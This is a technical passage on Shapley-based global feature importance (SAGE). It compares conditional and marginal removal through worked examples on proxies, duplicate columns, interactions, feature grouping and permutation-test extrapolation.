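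With any of these rules that use random draws, SAGE averages the predictions before calculating the loss, whereas the permutation test calculates the loss for each draw and then averages the losses. For the model $f = 2X_1$, shuffling $X_1$ raises the squared error by 8 on average, while marginal removal raises it by 4. The extra 4 comes from the random spread of the replacement values. Permutation scores and marginal SAGE values can therefore differ by a factor of two even when the model has only one feature.

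### The restricted model closest to the original

Covert and colleagues give three reasons for using conditional removal in their definition. It avoids inputs outside the data's support, and it links the definition to mutual information and explained variance. The conditional average is also closer to the original model than any other function of the known features.

For squared error the argument takes one line. Let $g(X_S)$ be any candidate for the restricted model, and let $f_S$ be the conditional average. Then

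$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g(X_S))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - f_S(X_S))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f_S(X_S) - g(X_S))^2\big].$$

The cross term vanishes because, among people with the same $X_S$, the differences between $f(X)$ and $f_S(X_S)$ average to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on $g$, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when $g = f_S$. A similar result holds for models that return class probabilities, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) in place of squared distance.

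In the blood-pressure example, the conditional predictions from height alone are 114 and 136. Their mean squared distance from the full model's predictions is 64. Marginal removal gives 120 and 130. Each is 6 units from the corresponding conditional prediction, so their mean squared distance from the full model's predictions is 64 + 36 = 100.

Covert and colleagues conclude that a less faithful restricted model may exaggerate how much removing features hurts performance. Here, for example, removing weight from the full model raises the expected loss by 64 under conditional removal and by 100 under marginal removal. But the scores sum to 185 under both rules, so marginal removal doesn't inflate them all. It raises the score of weight from 116.5 to 130 and lowers the score of height from 68.5 to 55.

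The argument also concerns closeness to the model, which differs from closeness to the truth when the model is flawed. Suppose the outcome is $X_1$ plus noise, but the model predicts $X_1 + X_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. With only $X_1$ known, the conditional average is $1.8X_1$, which reproduces the model's mistake. Marginal removal gives $X_1$, the best possible prediction, so the restricted model it produces is more accurate even though it is less faithful to the original model.

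In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues also argue from the laws of probability that a forecast made with no information should equal the average of the forecasts made after learning $X_1$. Marginal removal can violate this. Let $f = X_1X_2$, with the same two features. The average prediction is 0.8 when neither feature is known, but it is 0 once $X_1$ is known, whatever its value, because the replacement values of $X_2$ average to zero.

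Conditional averaging is provably the only way to extend a model to missing features that is consistent with the actual distribution of the data. Using the product of marginals is consistent with a hypothetical population whose features are all independent, and using a fixed baseline is consistent with one in which everyone has the baseline values. The proof treats the restricted model as a prediction from partial information. An analyst who only wants to know how the function $f$ responds to its inputs has no particular reason to require that the restricted model be such a prediction.

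### What changes under marginal removal

The Shapley formula is the same for every rule for making predictions without some features, but the consequences of its axioms for the features depend on the rule. The comparison below draws on the supplement by Covert and colleagues and on the Interpretable Machine Learning course slides *Shapley Additive Global Importance (SAGE)*.

| Property | Conditional removal | Marginal removal |
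|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | Loss avoided by the full model | The same |
| Two exact duplicates | Equal scores | Scores may differ |
| Feature that the model does not use | Score may be non-zero | Score is zero |
| Average of local loss-based scores | Yes | Yes, with marginal local scores |
| Effect of changing a feature's units | None | None |
| Link to information, for an optimal model | Yes | Not in general |

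The sum stays the same because each of these rules returns the model's own prediction when every feature is known and the average prediction over the population when none is known. A fixed baseline instead starts from the prediction at the baseline, so the total depends on which baseline is chosen, as with the 4 and the 8 above. The product of marginals can also change the starting prediction if the model contains interactions.

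Suppose a dataset contains height in centimetres and height in inches. Each column determines the other, so under conditional removal both add the same amount to any coalition, and symmetry gives them equal scores whatever the model's formula. Under marginal removal, the formula matters. If the model reads only the column in centimetres, the column in inches scores zero. If it reads both, marginal removal can give it impossible inputs, such as a patient who is both 190 centimetres and 63 inches tall.

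Under marginal removal, if changing $X_i$ never changes the model's output, fixing its value cannot change the average prediction, so every contribution is exactly zero. Conditional removal guarantees a zero only if $X_i$ also carries no further information about the prediction, whichever other features are known. A feature correlated with one the model uses normally doesn't meet this condition. Covert and colleagues give the example of a model that takes postal codes but not race. Race scores zero under marginal removal even if it is correlated with postal code, while conditional removal generally gives race a share of the credit. Whether race should receive that credit is one of the main disagreements between proponents of the two methods.

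Under either rule, a model may still use a feature that scores zero. In the earlier table of fitted coefficients, a coefficient twice the correct size also gave a SAGE value of 0. The features there were independent, so both rules give this value.

Marginal removal breaks the link to information because an optimal model does not stay optimal when features are removed this way. The predictions of 120 and 130 from height alone understate how informative height is about blood pressure, because they don't account for the relationship between height and weight.

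### Two correlated inputs, worked through

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$. The model $f = b_1X_1 + b_2X_2$ is optimal, so $Y$ equals $f$ plus unpredictable noise. The loss is squared error. The noise adds the same amount to every expected loss, so it cancels out of the predictive power.

When only $X_1$ is known, marginal removal averages the missing $X_2$ to 0, so the prediction is $b_1X_1$. This omits the whole term $b_2X_2$ and adds $b_2^2$ to the expected loss. Under conditional removal, the average of $X_2$ given $X_1$ is $rX_1$, so the prediction is $(b_1 + rb_2)X_1$. This omits only the part of $b_2X_2$ that cannot be predicted from $X_1$, and adds $b_2^2(1 - r^2)$ to the expected loss. Subtracting the added loss from the variance of $f$, which is $b_1^2 + 2rb_1b_2 + b_2^2$, gives the predictive power of each coalition.

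| Features known | $v(S)$, marginal | $v(S)$, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0$ | $0$ |
| $X_1$ | $b_1^2 + 2rb_1b_2$ | $b_1^2 + 2rb_1b_2 + r^2b_2^2$ |
| $X_2$ | $b_2^2 + 2rb_1b_2$ | $b_2^2 + 2rb_1b_2 + r^2b_1^2$ |
| Both | $b_1^2 + 2rb_1b_2 + b_2^2$ | $b_1^2 + 2rb_1b_2 + b_2^2$ |

Under marginal removal, $X_1$ adds $b_1^2 + 2rb_1b_2$ if it comes first. If it comes second, it adds the last row minus the third, which is $b_1^2$. The average of the two is its marginal score:

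$$\phi_1^{\text{marg}} = b_1^2 + r\,b_1b_2.$$

Under conditional removal, $X_1$ gains an extra $r^2b_2^2$ when it comes first, because it helps to predict the other term. When it comes second it loses $r^2b_1^2$, since $X_2$ has already predicted part of the term that belongs to $X_1$. Averaging again gives

$$\phi_1^{\text{cond}} = b_1^2 + r\,b_1b_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}r^2\big(b_2^2 - b_1^2\big).$$

Swapping the subscripts gives the scores of $X_2$. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, derived the conditional formula for the variance of a model's output, which gives the same game when the model is optimal. Their version allows the features to have any variances, which amounts to multiplying each coefficient in the formulas above by its feature's standard deviation.

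The two rules differ only in the last term. It is negative for the feature whose coefficient is larger in absolute value and positive for the other, so conditional removal moves credit from the larger coefficient to the smaller. The amount moved grows with the square of the correlation. It is zero when $r = 0$, and also when the coefficients have equal size, however strong the correlation. The gap between the two scores is $b_1^2 - b_2^2$ under marginal removal and $(1 - r^2)(b_1^2 - b_2^2)$ under conditional removal. So in this model the rules never rank the two features in opposite orders, but conditional removal brings their scores closer together.

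The same formulas apply to the blood-pressure example, although its features take only two values. With height and weight coded as −1 and 1, the coefficients are 5 for height and 10 for weight, and the correlation is 0.6. The marginal scores are 25 + 30 = 55 for height and 100 + 30 = 130 for weight. Conditional removal shifts ½ × 0.36 × 75 = 13.5 from weight to height, which gives 68.5 for height and 116.5 for weight, as in the previous section.

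| $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $r$ | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 4 and 0 | 2.72 and 1.28 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 5.6 and 2.6 | 4.64 and 3.56 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.8 | 2.4 and −0.6 | 1.44 and 0.36 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 and 3 | 4.5 and 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 |

In the first row the model is $2X_1$ and does not use $X_2$. Under conditional removal, $X_2$ contributes 2.56 if it comes first, because it allows the prediction $1.6X_2$, and nothing if it comes second, so its score is 1.28. The score of $X_1$ is the average of 4 and 1.44, or 2.72. These scores are 32 and 68 per cent of the total, matching the general formulas $r^2/2$ and $1 - r^2/2$ that Iooss and Prieur give for this case. If the correlation were perfect, the unused feature would receive half the credit.

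*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) tests an estimator against the same four exact values, 4 and 0 versus 2.72 and 1.28. Its simulated model also has an independent third feature with a coefficient of 1, and its loss compares restricted predictions with the model's own output instead of an observed outcome, but neither difference changes the four values.

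Published figures for this example sometimes differ because they use different summaries. Zhu and Apley analyse the same linear model but average the squared local Shapley values of the prediction. Under conditional removal with $b_2 = 0$, this gives $(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}r^2)b_1^2$ for the feature the model uses and $\tfrac{1}{4}r^2b_1^2$ for the other. With the numbers in the first row, these are 2.08 and 0.64. They add up to 2.72 instead of 4, so they do not divide the model's predictive power between the features.

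The fourth row shows that marginal removal can give an optimal model a negative score, which cannot happen under conditional removal. In the fifth row the two features are identical, so the models $2X_1 + X_2$ and $3X_1$ make the same predictions on all real data. Conditional removal gives each feature 4.5 in both models, but marginal removal gives 6 and 3 for the first model and 9 and 0 for the second.

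The last row illustrates an objection to both rules. Each feature has a coefficient of 1 but scores only 0.1. Zhu and Apley argue that importance scores should not have to add up to the variance of the predictions, because this requirement can make two influential features look irrelevant when they have a strong negative correlation. They would score each feature by the variance of its own term, which is 1 here. This is reasonable if somebody may later change the two features separately. In the existing population, however, the two terms nearly cancel. The predictions have a variance of only 0.2, so there are only 0.2 units of avoided loss to divide between the features.

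### Adding a third feature

The choice between the marginal and conditional rules can change which feature ranks first. Suppose the model $2X_1$ gains a term $1.8X_3$, with $X_2$ still unused and correlated at 0.8 with $X_1$. If $X_3$ is independent of the other two features and has variance 1, it scores the square of its coefficient, 3.24, under both rules. The marginal scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 4 and 0, so $X_1$ ranks first. Their conditional scores are 2.72 and 1.28, so $X_3$ ranks first.

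Conditional removal can also spread credit over several features that the model ignores. Interpretable Machine Learning uses a chain in which $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and the outcome is $X_3$ plus noise. If $X_1$ and all the noise terms have variance 1, the optimal model is $f = X_3$, with a predictive power of 3. Marginal removal assigns all of it to $X_3$. Under conditional removal, $X_1$ alone explains 1 unit, $X_2$ explains 2 and $X_3$ explains 3. All three features can explain the first unit, so they share it equally. $X_2$ and $X_3$ split the second, and $X_3$ gets all of the third. The scores are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6.

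When features interact, the removal rule can change the score even of a feature that is independent of all the others. Iooss and Prieur study the model $f = X_1 + X_2X_3$, in which $X_1$ and $X_3$ have correlation $r$ and $X_2$ is independent of both. With variances of 1, marginal removal gives scores of 1, ½ and ½. Their formulas for conditional removal give $1 - r^2/3$ for $X_1$ and $\tfrac{1}{2} + r^2/6$ for each of the others, or about 0.79, 0.61 and 0.61 when $r = 0.8$. $X_2$ scores higher under conditional removal because $X_1$ helps to predict $X_3$, and $X_2$ is useful even when $X_3$ is known only roughly. Under marginal removal, the replacement values of $X_3$ average to zero, so $X_2$ adds nothing until $X_3$ is known.

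## Conditional removal: credit for information

Under conditional removal, a feature can earn credit because the model uses it directly or because its value helps predict missing features. In the blood-pressure model, height earns credit for both reasons. The restricted model predicts 11 points above or below the average when it is given only height. Five of those points come from the height term, and the other 6 come from using height to predict weight.

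A conditional score measures how much knowing a feature helps to reconstruct accurate predictions, whether directly or through its relationship with other features. Chen and colleagues associate conditional Shapley values with questions about a model's informational dependencies, and note that these values can reveal hidden dependencies.

If the model is flawed, the same mechanism can give negative scores to features that are merely correlated with the one causing the error. In the earlier example, a bug that adds or subtracts 5 points depending on a coin toss gave the coin a score of −25. If the data also contain a second coin that the model never reads but that matches the first 80 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.6, then knowing the second coin lets the restricted model partly reproduce the bug. This adds 9 units of loss if the second coin comes before the first, and nothing if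 it comes after. The second coin therefore scores −4.5, and the first coin's score rises to −20.5.

Two irrelevant features can be correlated with each other and both score zero, as long as neither helps to predict a relevant one. Reyero Lobo and colleagues put the condition slightly too strongly when they write that a feature scores zero only if it is completely independent of the target and of every other feature. In most real tables, though, few features will meet even the weaker condition.

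### Credit for proxies

A proxy is a feature that the model does not use but that is correlated with one it does use. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated the simplest case, with two normally distributed features that had a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that depended only on the first. They estimated SAGE values using gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, with 10,000 samples and 100 repetitions. The second feature received a nonzero score.

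By Iooss and Prieur's formula, the proxy's share should be 0.6²/2, or 18 per cent. Reyero Lobo and colleagues conclude from their simulation only that proxies receive credit, and the simulation is weaker evidence for the exact share.

The credit does not disappear with more data. In a larger simulation with ten correlated features, the same researchers varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000, and conditional SAGE kept giving importance to features that played no part in the outcome. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, it gave a nonzero score to the year, which they argue is unimportant, though they concede that it might matter in a way their models missed. So they added an artificial feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real ones but no information of its own. The methods that credit proxies generally gave it a nonzero score too.

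With many correlated features, a proxy's score can be large. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance: A Closer Look at Shapley Values and LOCO*, consider an outcome that is the sum of several identical features, plus one more identical feature with a coefficient of zero. With nine used features, each with variance 1 and coefficient 1, the predictions have a variance of 81. All ten features carry the same information, so each scores 8.1, including the one the model does not use. (Their paper prints a formula that would give the unused feature 100, more than the total available.)

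In sensitivity analysis, this behaviour is called "Shapley's joke". *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) defines the inputs concerned as exogenous, meaning the output can be written as a function of the other inputs alone. An analyst can often recognize such an input by looking at its separate contributions instead of their average. Iooss and Prieur note that a feature that is informative alone but adds nothing once all the others are known must be correlated with them.

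### Dilution by duplicates

Suppose a model is $2X_1 + 1.5X_2$, with two independent features of variance 1. Their scores are 4 and 2.25. If we add a second copy of $X_1$ to the table, the two copies carry the same information, so they split the score of 4 and get 2 each. $X_2$ still scores 2.25 and now ranks first.

With $k$ copies, each scores $4/k$, so ten copies would score 0.4 each. Verdinelli and Wasserman object that readers would conclude from such scores that none of the copies matters. The duplicate does not have to be exact. If the model uses $X_1$ but not the proxy, a correlation above about 0.94 between the two is enough to push $X_1$ below $X_2$.

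Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) generalize this in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. If a model is trained on columns A, B and C, and C always equals B, it can be rewritten as a model of A and B alone by using B in place of C. The two versions return the same prediction for every real case, but the Shapley values of both A and B generally differ between them. The scores therefore depend on which redundant columns the analyst lists as players, and the model's behaviour on real data doesn't determine that choice.

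Their formulas are for single predictions, but the argument also applies to global scores, which are averages of local ones. In the blood-pressure example, let A be height and B be weight, and suppose the clinic stores weight a second time in another unit. Height contributes 121 if it comes before every weight column and 16 otherwise. It comes first in half of the orders when there is one weight column, and in a third when there are two.

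| Columns listed | Height | Each weight column | All weight columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height, weight | 68.5 | 116.5 | 116.5 |
| Height, weight, weight again | 51 | 67 | 134 |

Each weight column gets less credit than the single column did, but together they get 17.5 units more, all of it taken from height. Height and weight carry some of the same information, and whichever is added first gets the credit for it. A second weight column makes it more likely that weight is added before height.

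When features complement each other, duplication has the opposite effect. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, give an example with three independent binary features, where the outcome is 1 if $f_1$ is 1 and at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$ is 1. They measure worth by mutual information, here in bits. The scores are 0.65 for $f_1$ and 0.15 for each of the others. After they add three copies of $f_1$, each of the four identical features scores 0.15, and $f_2$ and $f_3$ rise to 0.18. The four together score about 0.59, less than $f_1$ scored alone. Knowing $f_1$ adds 0.55 bits when no other feature is known and 0.75 when $f_2$ and $f_3$ are known. With four copies, one of them usually comes early in the ordering, before $f_2$ and $f_3$ are both known, when it adds less information.

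The same researchers tested this on data from 571 patients, using the 50 breast cancer genes from the 2020 SAGE experiments. They retrained a logistic regression for each coalition, so the scores describe universal predictive power rather than one fixed model. When they added three copies of the top-ranked gene, BCL11A, its Shapley value fell and the third-ranked gene moved to first. This is a serious problem for biologists, because a laboratory that suspects a certain mechanism may measure many proteins related to it, and each will then look less important.

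Catav and colleagues propose scoring each feature by its largest contribution to any coalition instead of its average contribution. Adding exact copies of a feature does not change this score, and in the breast cancer test the top three genes kept their order. However, the scores no longer add up to the model's total predictive power. In the example at the start of this subsection, the two copies would score 4 each and $X_2$ would score 2.25, which adds up to 10.25 instead of 6.25. Proxies also score higher under this method. The proxy in the 0.6 simulation would get the 36 per cent of the variance that it explains alone, instead of 18 per cent.

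Kumar and colleagues also discuss using causal knowledge to allow only orders in which causes come before their effects. If the second weight column is computed from the first, it then always comes later and scores zero. They write that the other scores go back to their two-column values. But if every permitted order has equal weight, the duplicate still affects the other scores. Height comes first in only a third of those orders, so it scores 51 instead of 68.5.

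Kumar and colleagues are especially concerned about audits for discrimination. If a sensitive attribute is perfectly correlated with an innocuous feature, two auditors can compute different scores for the attribute in the same model because only one of them included both columns in the analysis. In the example with scores of 4 and 2.25, including the innocuous feature would halve the sensitive attribute's score.

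### A proxy inside an interaction

In the cases so far, the proxy was informative by itself. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, describe one that is useless alone and still earns credit. Let $Z$ and $W$ be independent, normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the outcome be

$$Y = ZW + \text{noise}.$$

A third feature, $Q$, has the same distribution and a correlation of $r$ with $Z$, but is independent of $W$. It might be a cheaper measurement of whatever $Z$ measures. The optimal model is $ZW$, whose variance is 1, so there is 1 unit of predictive power to divide.

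No feature has any predictive power alone. Someone who knows $Z$ but not $W$ cannot tell whether the product is positive or negative, so the best prediction is zero. The same applies to $W$ and $Q$, and to $Z$ and $Q$ together. $Z$ and $W$ together have a predictive power of 1. Given $Q$ and $W$, the best guess for $Z$ is $rQ$, so the prediction is $rQW$ and the predictive power is $r^2$. The six orders of arrival then give these contributions:

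| Order | $Z$ adds | $W$ adds | $Q$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z, W, Q$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $Z, Q, W$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $W, Z, Q$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $W, Q, Z$ | $1 - r^2$ | 0 | $r^2$ |
| $Q, Z, W$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $Q, W, Z$ | $1 - r^2$ | $r^2$ | 0 |
| Average | $\tfrac12 - \tfrac13 r^2$ | $\tfrac12 + \tfrac16 r^2$ | $\tfrac16 r^2$ |

$Q$ receives credit only in the order $W$, $Q$, $Z$. With $r = 0.8$, the scores are about 0.29 for $Z$, 0.61 for $W$ and 0.11 for $Q$.

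The proxy also affects the score of $W$, with which it is uncorrelated. Without $Q$ in the table, $Z$ and $W$ would score ½ each. Adding $Q$ lowers $Z$'s score by $r^2/3$, and half of that goes to $W$. $W$ gains because it can now combine with either $Z$ or $Q$, so it is more often useful when it is added, while $Z$ loses because $Q$ partially substitutes for it. At $r = 0.8$, $W$ scores more than twice as much as $Z$, although the formula $ZW$ is symmetric in the two, so the scores would be badly misleading as a description of the formula.

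Yasenov and Adams-Cohen nevertheless write that assigning shared credit to a proxy "is not an error". Whether they are right depends on what an importance score is supposed to measure.

### The minimal axiom and the reply

The main objection to conditional scores is that they credit features nobody needs. Reyero Lobo and colleagues build it on a requirement they call the minimal axiom. A feature should have zero importance exactly when it tells us nothing about the outcome beyond what all the other features already tell us:

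$$\text{importance of } X_j = 0 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad X_j \text{ is independent of } Y \text{ given all other features.}$$

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A feature is important if predictions get worse without it.
2. If a feature adds nothing to all the others together, the best predictions do not get worse without it.
3. Such a feature should therefore score zero.
4. Conditional removal gives it a positive score if it adds something to any smaller coalition.
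5. So conditional scores do not measure importance.

The first premise comes from Covert and colleagues, who define important features as "those whose absence degrades $f$'s performance". The fourth holds because an optimal model under squared error or cross-entropy has no negative contributions, so a single positive one makes the average positive. In the example above, one of $Q$'s six contributions is positive, so its average is positive.

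Reyero Lobo and colleagues focus mainly on scientific discovery, where a positive score for an irrelevant gene may lead a laboratory to study the wrong target. They add that a list in which nearly every feature has some importance is hard to use. *MinShap* (2026) makes the related point that even a ranking by Shapley values cannot generally recover the best subset of features to keep.

Conditional scores of an optimal model satisfy half of the axiom. As *MinShap* notes, a Shapley value of zero implies that the feature adds nothing to all the others. An exact score of zero is therefore good evidence that a feature is redundant. A positive score is not evidence that the feature is needed, because a feature that adds nothing to all the others can also have a positive score.

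The argument is weakest at the step from the first premise to the third. "Without it" can mean that only this feature is missing, or that some of the others are missing too. Covert and colleagues define predictive power for every coalition, and $Q$ improves predictions when $Z$ is unavailable. The minimal axiom uses only the comparison in which all the other features are known. That comparison is sensible for someone deciding whether to drop one column from a complete table, but it is not part of the meaning of "important".

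If the axiom is applied without restriction, two exact duplicates must both score zero because neither adds anything to the other, even if dropping both would make the model useless. Reyero Lobo and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they suggest first filtering out repeated columns or choosing one to represent the group. This advice is reasonable, but it means that their approach also requires someone to decide which redundant columns to include.

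They accept that how to treat redundancy depends on the purpose. In their example of predicting house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information. An analyst who wants to know what each feature contributes uniquely may want to discount both, while one who cares about predictive usefulness may not, since either would be a good predictor.

The reply to the objection is that sharing credit with a proxy is correct if the question is about information. Kumar and colleagues trace this position to work by Adler and others on auditing models for indirect influence. On that view, a feature's information content includes whatever it reveals about other features. If an auditor examined the earlier model, which uses postal codes but not race, a score of zero for race would hide the connection between the two. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give a less contentious use, which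 is dividing credit among several correlated measurements of the same underlying quantity. Giving all the credit to the one that happens to be in the outcome formula would be arbitrary.

I think this reply succeeds against the claim that proxy credit is a mistake, but it does less to justify the particular amount.

In the 0.6 simulation, the proxy explains 36 per cent of the variance alone and 0 per cent beyond the other feature. Both figures are easy to interpret as measures of information. The score of 18 per cent is their average, which has a clear interpretation only for someone who needs shares that add up to the total. Verdinelli and Wasserman make this objection to Shapley values in general, asking what a value of 7.2 means and why anyone should care about the many coalitions that would make poor models.

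One compromise is to report a second set of shares alongside Shapley effects. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) recommends another way to divide the output variance. Its shares are also nonnegative and sum to the total, but exogenous inputs, which the model doesn't use, get nothing. Comparing the two sets shows which inputs have a Shapley effect only because they are correlated with inputs the model uses.

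### Scoring groups of features

Analysts can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance which features belong together and treating each group as one player. The worth of a set of groups is the predictive power of all the features in them, and the Shapley formula stays the same. *groupShapley* (2021) does this for single predictions, and *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) does it for global scores. Putting fifty features into five groups also reduces the number of coalitions from about $10^{15}$ to 32.

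Grouping prevents dilution by duplicates as long as all the copies are in the same group. With all the weight columns in one group, height scores 68.5 and weight 116.5, no matter how many times the clinic stores weight. In the interaction example, grouping $Z$ with $Q$ gives the pair ½ and $W$ the other ½, so the proxy no longer raises $W$'s score.

Adding up the members' individual scores does not have the same effect. The two weight columns sum to 134, not 116.5, and at $r = 0.8$ the scores of $Z$ and $Q$ sum to 0.39, not 0.5. In general, such sums are not the Shapley values of the game between groups, as *groupShapley* points out, so each group has to be treated as a player from the start.

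A group's score gives the analyst no information about its individual members. For example, a score of ½ for the group of $Z$ and $Q$ does not show that the model uses only $Z$. The Owen value, which *Why Groups Matter* (2024) describes briefly, restores some of this detail by dividing each group's score among its members with a second application of the Shapley rule. In effect, it averages over only those orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. For the interaction example, this gives $\tfrac12 - \tfrac14 r^2$ to $Z$, $\tfrac14 r^2$ to $Q$ and ½ to $W$. The proxy no longer affects the score of $W$, but $Q$ itself gets more than before, 0.16 instead of 0.11 at $r = 0.8$. Duplicates within a group still reduce one another's scores.

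The analyst also has to decide which features to group, and correlation is a matter of degree. Two columns for weight obviously belong together. Height and weight, with a correlation of 0.6, could be grouped or kept separate, and a single group for both would score 185 without showing the importance of either. Features in different groups can still be correlated, so one group can receive credit as a proxy for another.

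To avoid committing to one grouping, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with the feature of interest, repeatedly adding the feature most correlated with the group so far, and plotting the group's importance at each step. They measure importance by the loss from leaving the whole group out, which never falls as the group grows. In their simulation, where three features had pairwise correlations of 0.95, correlation caused less understatement of importance as the group grew. A sharp rise when a feature joins suggests that it had been substituting for those already in the group, but a strong feature with information of its own would also produce a rise.

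## Marginal removal: credit for what the model computes

An analyst cannot tell from conditional scores which features a model uses, because proxies share the credit. Marginal scores are a much better guide to this. A feature's marginal score is the average fall in loss when its real values replace values taken from randomly chosen patients.

With marginal removal, height alone moves the blood-pressure model's prediction by 5 points, the height term's contribution, instead of 11. Covert and colleagues note that sampling this way makes the scores reflect the model's mechanism more and each feature's information value less.

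### Unused features score zero

Suppose that changing $X_i$ never changes the model's output, so that $f(x) = h(x_{-i})$ for some function $h$ of the other features. Take any coalition $S$ without $i$, and let $R$ be the missing features other than $i$. Before $X_i$ becomes known, the restricted model is

$$f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_i, X_R)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x_S, X_R)\big].$$

Once $X_i$ is known, it is

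$$f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x_S, x_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, x_i, X_R)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x_S, X_R)\big].$$

The two predictions are identical for every case, so the expected loss is the same under any loss function. Every contribution of $X_i$ is therefore zero, and so is its score. This holds regardless of correlations or the model's accuracy.

Under conditional removal the second line fails, because the distribution of $X_R$ then depends on $x_i$.

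Gnasso tested this difference on the earlier example, in which the model uses $X_1$ but not its proxy $X_2$. In 60 datasets of 500 cases each, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the conditional score of $X_2$ excluded zero in every dataset. The interval for its marginal score excluded zero in 5 per cent of the datasets, about the rate expected when the true score is zero.

The guarantee applies to the fitted function, not to the process that generated the data. A flexible model may respond slightly to a column that has no effect on the outcome, and that column can then get a nonzero score. The guarantee also requires that changing the column doesn't change the output at any input that marginal removal generates, including inputs no real person could have.

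### Licensed twelve-year-olds

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a model that takes a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. If nobody under 16 can have a licence, marginal removal creates some impossible rows.

Suppose that 20 per cent of a population are under 16, 30 per cent are older without a licence and 50 per cent are older with one. Licence holders drive 10 hours a week on average, and everyone else drives 0. Two decision trees make the best possible predictions. Tree A checks only the licence. Tree B predicts 0 for anyone under 16 and checks the licence only for everyone else. The trees agree on every real person, but for a licensed 12-year-old tree A predicts 10 hours and tree B predicts 0. No data can settle which is right, because no such person exists. Both trees are extrapolating, so their outputs depend only on how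 their rules happen to extend to a region without people.

| | Age | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Tree A, marginal | 0 | 25 |
| Tree B, marginal | 3.5 | 21.5 |
| Either tree, conditional | 3.1 | 21.9 |

Age matters in tree B partly because of these impossible drivers. When only the licence is known, a fifth of the borrowed ages are under 16, so the average prediction for a licence holder is 8 hours instead of 10. Using the real age corrects this, so age gets some credit. Tree A doesn't use age, so age scores zero there.

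### Shuffling and extrapolation

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) provide the standard evidence on this problem in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. They studied the permutation test on simulated data. The outcome was a linear function of ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the other five had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All the features were independent except the first two, which had a correlation parameter of 0.9.

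They trained random forests, neural networks with 20 hidden units and linear models on 2,000 observations, and averaged the importance rankings over repeated simulations. When all ten features were independent, the three kinds of model ranked them in the order of their coefficients. With the correlation, the forests and neural networks ranked the first two features above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above the one with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models kept the correct order.

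More data reduced the overstatement but did not always remove it. In a second version, the correlated features had coefficients of 0.8, which should have given them an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. The researchers varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. The overstatement disappeared in large samples when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the average rank fell as the sample grew and never went below 5.

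A smaller experiment shows how the forests go wrong. The outcome was $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ was irrelevant but strongly correlated with $X_1$. The 200 training points lay along a diagonal band, while the shuffled points filled the whole square. In an empty corner, each tree predicted the average outcome of training points from one end of the band or the other, depending on its splits, so changing $X_2$ could change the forest's prediction a lot. The neural networks were instead unstable in the empty corners, where a hundred of them, trained on similar data, disagreed much more than they did near the data. Hooker and colleagues add that extrapolation is only part of the reason both correlated features rose in the main simulation. Their combined signal is also stronger, so the trees split on them more often.

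Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose. The researchers treat a permutation score as an estimate of what the same calculation would give for the true function, and by that standard the scores are biased. They set aside the case of an auditor who takes the trained model as given. The forest does respond to $X_2$ at those inputs, so the auditor's remaining question is whether its behaviour there matters.

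Hooker and colleagues warn that some implementations of Shapley values have the same flaw, but they did not test any, and I think their main result carries over only in part. They judged importance rankings by the order of the coefficients, but marginal SAGE values don't measure that order. For the true function in their simulation, the earlier formula $b_1^2 + r\,b_1b_2$ gives each correlated feature about 1.9 times the score of an independent feature with the same coefficient. That is more than the 1.44 for the feature with a coefficient of 1.2, so marginal SAGE would rank the correlated pair above that feature even without extrapolation.

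The extrapolation errors also enter the two kinds of score differently. With two features, the marginal score of $X_1$ is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) + v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})\big].$$

Only the coalitions with one known feature create unrealistic rows. Suppose poor extrapolation adds $e_1$ to the loss when only $X_1$ is known and $e_2$ when only $X_2$ is known. Then $\phi_1$ changes by $\tfrac12(e_2 - e_1)$ and $\phi_2$ by the opposite amount. If the errors are equal, they cancel. A comparable error would raise both permutation scores, because each score includes it once with a positive sign. SAGE also averages the predictions before calculating the loss, which smooths out some of the erratic behaviour of neural networks far from the data.

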